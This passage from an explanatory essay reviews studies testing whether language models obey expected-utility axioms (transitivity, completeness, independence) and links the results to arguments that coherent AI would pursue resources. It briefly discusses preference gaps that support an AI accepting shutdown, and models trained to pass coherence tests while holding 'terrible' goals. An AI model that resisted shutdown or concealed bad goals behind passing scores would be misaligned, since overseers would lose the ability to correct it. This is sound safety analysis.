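| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

For the middle column, options A and B were the same portfolio. A score near zero means that the model almost always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does the model no harm, since it gets the same portfolio either way. They corrected for it by averaging the two orders before they scored transitivity. This leaves their transitivity scores open to the objection from Wasson and colleagues.

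For the last column, they added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two and measured how much this changed the odds between the original two. A fifteenfold change in the odds would produce Gemma 4's score of 0.122. Llama 3.1 (8B) appears much steadier, but partly because it barely responds to the portfolios, so it has little preference for a third option to disturb. When one portfolio is worth one unit more on a model's fitted utility scale, Gemma 4 picks it about 81% of the time and Llama about 51%, which is close to chance.

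Three of Buchanan and Foster's labels resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but refer to other properties:

- *Completeness* is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on offer. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored 0.758 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. A perfect score shows that a model follows the format, which it can do by picking arbitrarily between options it cannot compare.
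- *Continuity* requires the model to switch at some point as one portfolio gradually improves. The theorem's axiom is about mixing lotteries.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the rule about adding a worse option. The theorem's independence axiom is about mixing two lotteries with the same third one.

Transitivity is therefore the only one of the theorem's four axioms directly at issue here, and it is also the one on which the models did well.

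Buchanan and Foster then fitted a simple utility function to each model's choices, equal to the expected return minus a penalty for risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but the size of the penalty varied almost fourfold. According to the fitted functions, GPT-4o would usually choose a portfolio with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% over one with 12% and 30%, while Qwen 3 would usually choose the second. Neither choice is incoherent, but a client who followed Qwen 3's advice would end up with much more risk than one who followed GPT-4o's.

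### Reasoning before answering

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) set out to test all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. Their main finding is that models comply with the axioms more often when they write out their reasoning before answering. Telling models to act angry or afraid slightly reduced their compliance. They conclude that nobody should rely on non-reasoning models in economic settings, because these often fail even basic requirements of rationality. The effect of reasoning is useful evidence, but several of the tests measure less than their names suggest.

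To test completeness, Tak and colleagues asked each question in both orders and allowed the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". They counted a violation if the model's choice changed with the order, or if it answered that it couldn't decide. Indecision does violate completeness, so this scoring is correct as a test of the axiom. But a model can score low either because it has a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, or because it tends to pick whichever option is listed first. Improving one option slightly and asking again would help to distinguish these two causes.

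Calling the score "rationality" is more questionable, because Thornley has shown that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies. His proposal for an AI that accepts shutdown depends on such gaps, and a developer who trained a model to raise this score would be training them away.

For the tests of independence and continuity, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain. An agent that calculates average winnings correctly and picks the highest will satisfy both axioms, so these tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic. They don't reveal what it would prefer without the instruction. One of the independence questions is easier still:

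- Option A gives $30 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise.
- Option B gives $20 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise.

A is better in one case and equal in the other, so the model doesn't have to weigh a larger prize against a smaller chance, as it would in the Allais choices, where many people violate independence.

In the continuity test, the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises in steps of five percentage points, and the model passes if it switches from the certain sum to the gamble only once. This is a reasonable test of whether the model prefers better odds, but an agent that violates continuity can also pass it. The standard example of such an agent puts avoiding death before everything else. If the choice were between a certain $5 and a gamble that yields either $10 or death, it would take the $5 until the gamble carried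 no risk of death, then switch once and pass.

The models' written reasoning also raises the question of whether their answers express preferences at all. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't receive money and had no preferences, but also that the user might expect it to pick the larger sum. An experimenter who saw only the one-word answer would miss this reasoning.

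In other tests, which gave models no instructions about a goal, Tak and colleagues found behaviour that looks exploitable. They asked models for the highest price they would pay for an object such as a mug, and the lowest price they would accept for it if they owned it. On average, every model they tested set its selling price below its buying price, the opposite of the usual human pattern. If a model acted on such prices, a trader could repeatedly sell it a mug and buy it back for less, which is a money pump. Yet the models calculate expected values well when asked to choose between lotteries.

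### Incoherence as variance

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. To measure this, they repeat a task many times and split the average squared error into squared bias and variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ among themselves. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

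Suppose the correct answer to a question is 5, and two models each have an average squared error of 1. One answers 4 every time, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other answers 4 half the time and 6 the other half, so its average answer is correct, its error is all variance, and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They found that the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers infer that future failures may often look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

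This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes models comply better with the axioms, because the two studies measured different properties. If the pizza diner has the same circular preferences every day, the diner's choices violate transitivity with no variance. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions it likes equally has high variance, but it doesn't violate any axiom. Hägele and colleagues also measure error against the correct answer to a task, whereas the axioms concern only how an agent's own preferences fit together.

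Incoherence is also measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a system improves. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2 while incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. These results therefore don't refute step 3 of the argument about AI, but they are relevant to step 4, because a system that rarely pursues the same goal twice is less likely to carry out a long plan to gain resources.

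### Using representation theorems to test and train

Andrews proposes that developers take their tests directly from representation theorems. Because these theorems hold in both directions, checking the axioms checks everything that the theory implies about the answers collected. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other. He describes three versions, each with a penalty for incoherence:

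- For beliefs, the model states probabilities for related events, and the penalty is the profit that the best Dutch book guarantees per dollar staked.
- For preferences, the model spends budgets at various prices, and the penalty is the amount by which its cost efficiency score falls short of 1.
- For beliefs and preferences together, the model buys tickets that pay out in different states of the world, and the penalty measures how far its purchases are from fitting any single set of probabilities and utilities.

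The last version can catch an inconsistency that the others miss. Suppose a model is twice offered tickets on tomorrow's weather, each paying $10 if it is right. In the first offer, rain tickets cost $4 and dry tickets $2, and the model spends $56 on 10 rain tickets and 8 dry ones. In the second, all tickets cost $3, and it spends $9 on 1 rain ticket and 2 dry ones. Some utility function fits these purchases if we treat the tickets as ordinary goods, because the second budget was too small to buy the first bundle. But an expected utility maximiser that dislikes risk would buy more rain tickets than dry ones in the first offer only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as a dry day. It would buy more dry tickets in the second only if it thought a dry day at least as likely as rain, so no single probability of rain fits both purchases. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved the general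 theorem behind this test in 2015, and Andrews knows of no study that has applied it to language models.

Researchers have tried the second version. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend and found average efficiency scores above 0.997, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. Each problem had only two goods, and there were few budgets, so tests with more of both might find more violations. The score can also equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this if the model spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on the current prices and income.

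A developer could report these penalties as test results or add them to the quantity that training minimises. Andrews would count it as a violation if rewording a problem changed the model's answer. But he would test consistency only within a single role, such as weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers in every role.

His main warning is that a model could satisfy all the axioms and still have "terrible" beliefs and goals, so he wants the penalties to supplement other training methods. The choice of axioms also matters. Standard expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, but some people would want an AI system to be cautious in this way.

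Buchanan and Foster's last experiment shows that passing coherence tests reveals little about a system's aims, because training made two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) largely coherent while giving them different preferences. One copy was trained to be almost indifferent to risk and the other to be more averse to it. Training penalised cycles, unequal treatment of identical portfolios, and changes in the odds when a worse option appeared. On new portfolios, the two copies scored 1.000 and 0.958 for transitivity, and both scored above 0.98 for treating identical portfolios equally. Their measured risk penalties were 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the margin of error, but their published standard errors put both outside it.

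A system can even pass while ignoring what the goods are. If it always spends half its budget on each of two goods, it gets a perfect efficiency score, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. When developers have trained a system to pass, a good score shows that the training worked on problems like those in the test. It isn't evidence that the system would be equally consistent in other tasks, and it doesn't support Omohundro's prediction that capable systems become coherent by themselves. Step 3 may still be true of such a system, but the reason would be that its developers wanted coherence, not that the system was avoiding losses.

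### Which systems the tests cover

| Study | Systems tested | Task |
|---|---|---|
| *Utility Engineering* | language models available by February 2025 | choosing between described outcomes |
| Tak and colleagues | several families, including Qwen3 (4B and 8B), Olmo 3 (7B) and Llama 3.1 | choosing between sums of money, lotteries and moral options |
| Buchanan and Foster | GPT-4o and 4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and seven open models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba | choosing between portfolios |
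| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick | judging which of two wrongs is worse |
| Hägele and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 | answering questions and writing programs |

None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. The methods also exclude some systems. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't disclose token probabilities. Their study and Buchanan and Foster's both used models that answer without reasoning first. Tak and colleagues identify some of their models as reasoning before they answer, but those models are small.

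The tests of the axioms also consist of short questions about imaginary choices, and the model's answers have no consequences for it. The argument about AI concerns systems that act over long periods and can lose something they want. An experiment closer to that argument would give a system a goal and real resources, offer it a series of trades, and record whether it ended up with less than it could have kept.

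### Carrying out the check

1. Compare the definition of each axiom in the experiment with the definition in the theorem.
2. Look for instructions, such as "maximise your monetary gain", that supply the preference the experiment is supposed to discover.
3. Work out how well a system would score if it tossed coins or always picked the first option.
4. Find out whether the experimenters averaged the answers before testing them, and whether developers had trained the system on similar tests.
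5. Restrict the conclusion to the systems and kinds of choice in the experiment.

An argument fails this check if it cites a high "coherence" score without naming the axiom and the options, or if it treats transitive choices between portfolios as evidence that a system has complete preferences about the future of the world. A critic's argument also fails if it cites Grok's reversed moral ranking as proof that no advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Step 3 is about sufficiently advanced AI, so its defenders can answer that Grok isn't advanced enough. But their forecast can't be tested unless they state how capable a system must be before cycles in its preferences would count as evidence against the forecast.

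These results can support or undermine the linking premise that a given system satisfies the axioms, but they have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Where Grok's choices form a cycle, they violate transitivity, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply to them. If a future system produced no cycles in a million trials, we would have much better reason to think that its preferences among the tested options are transitive.
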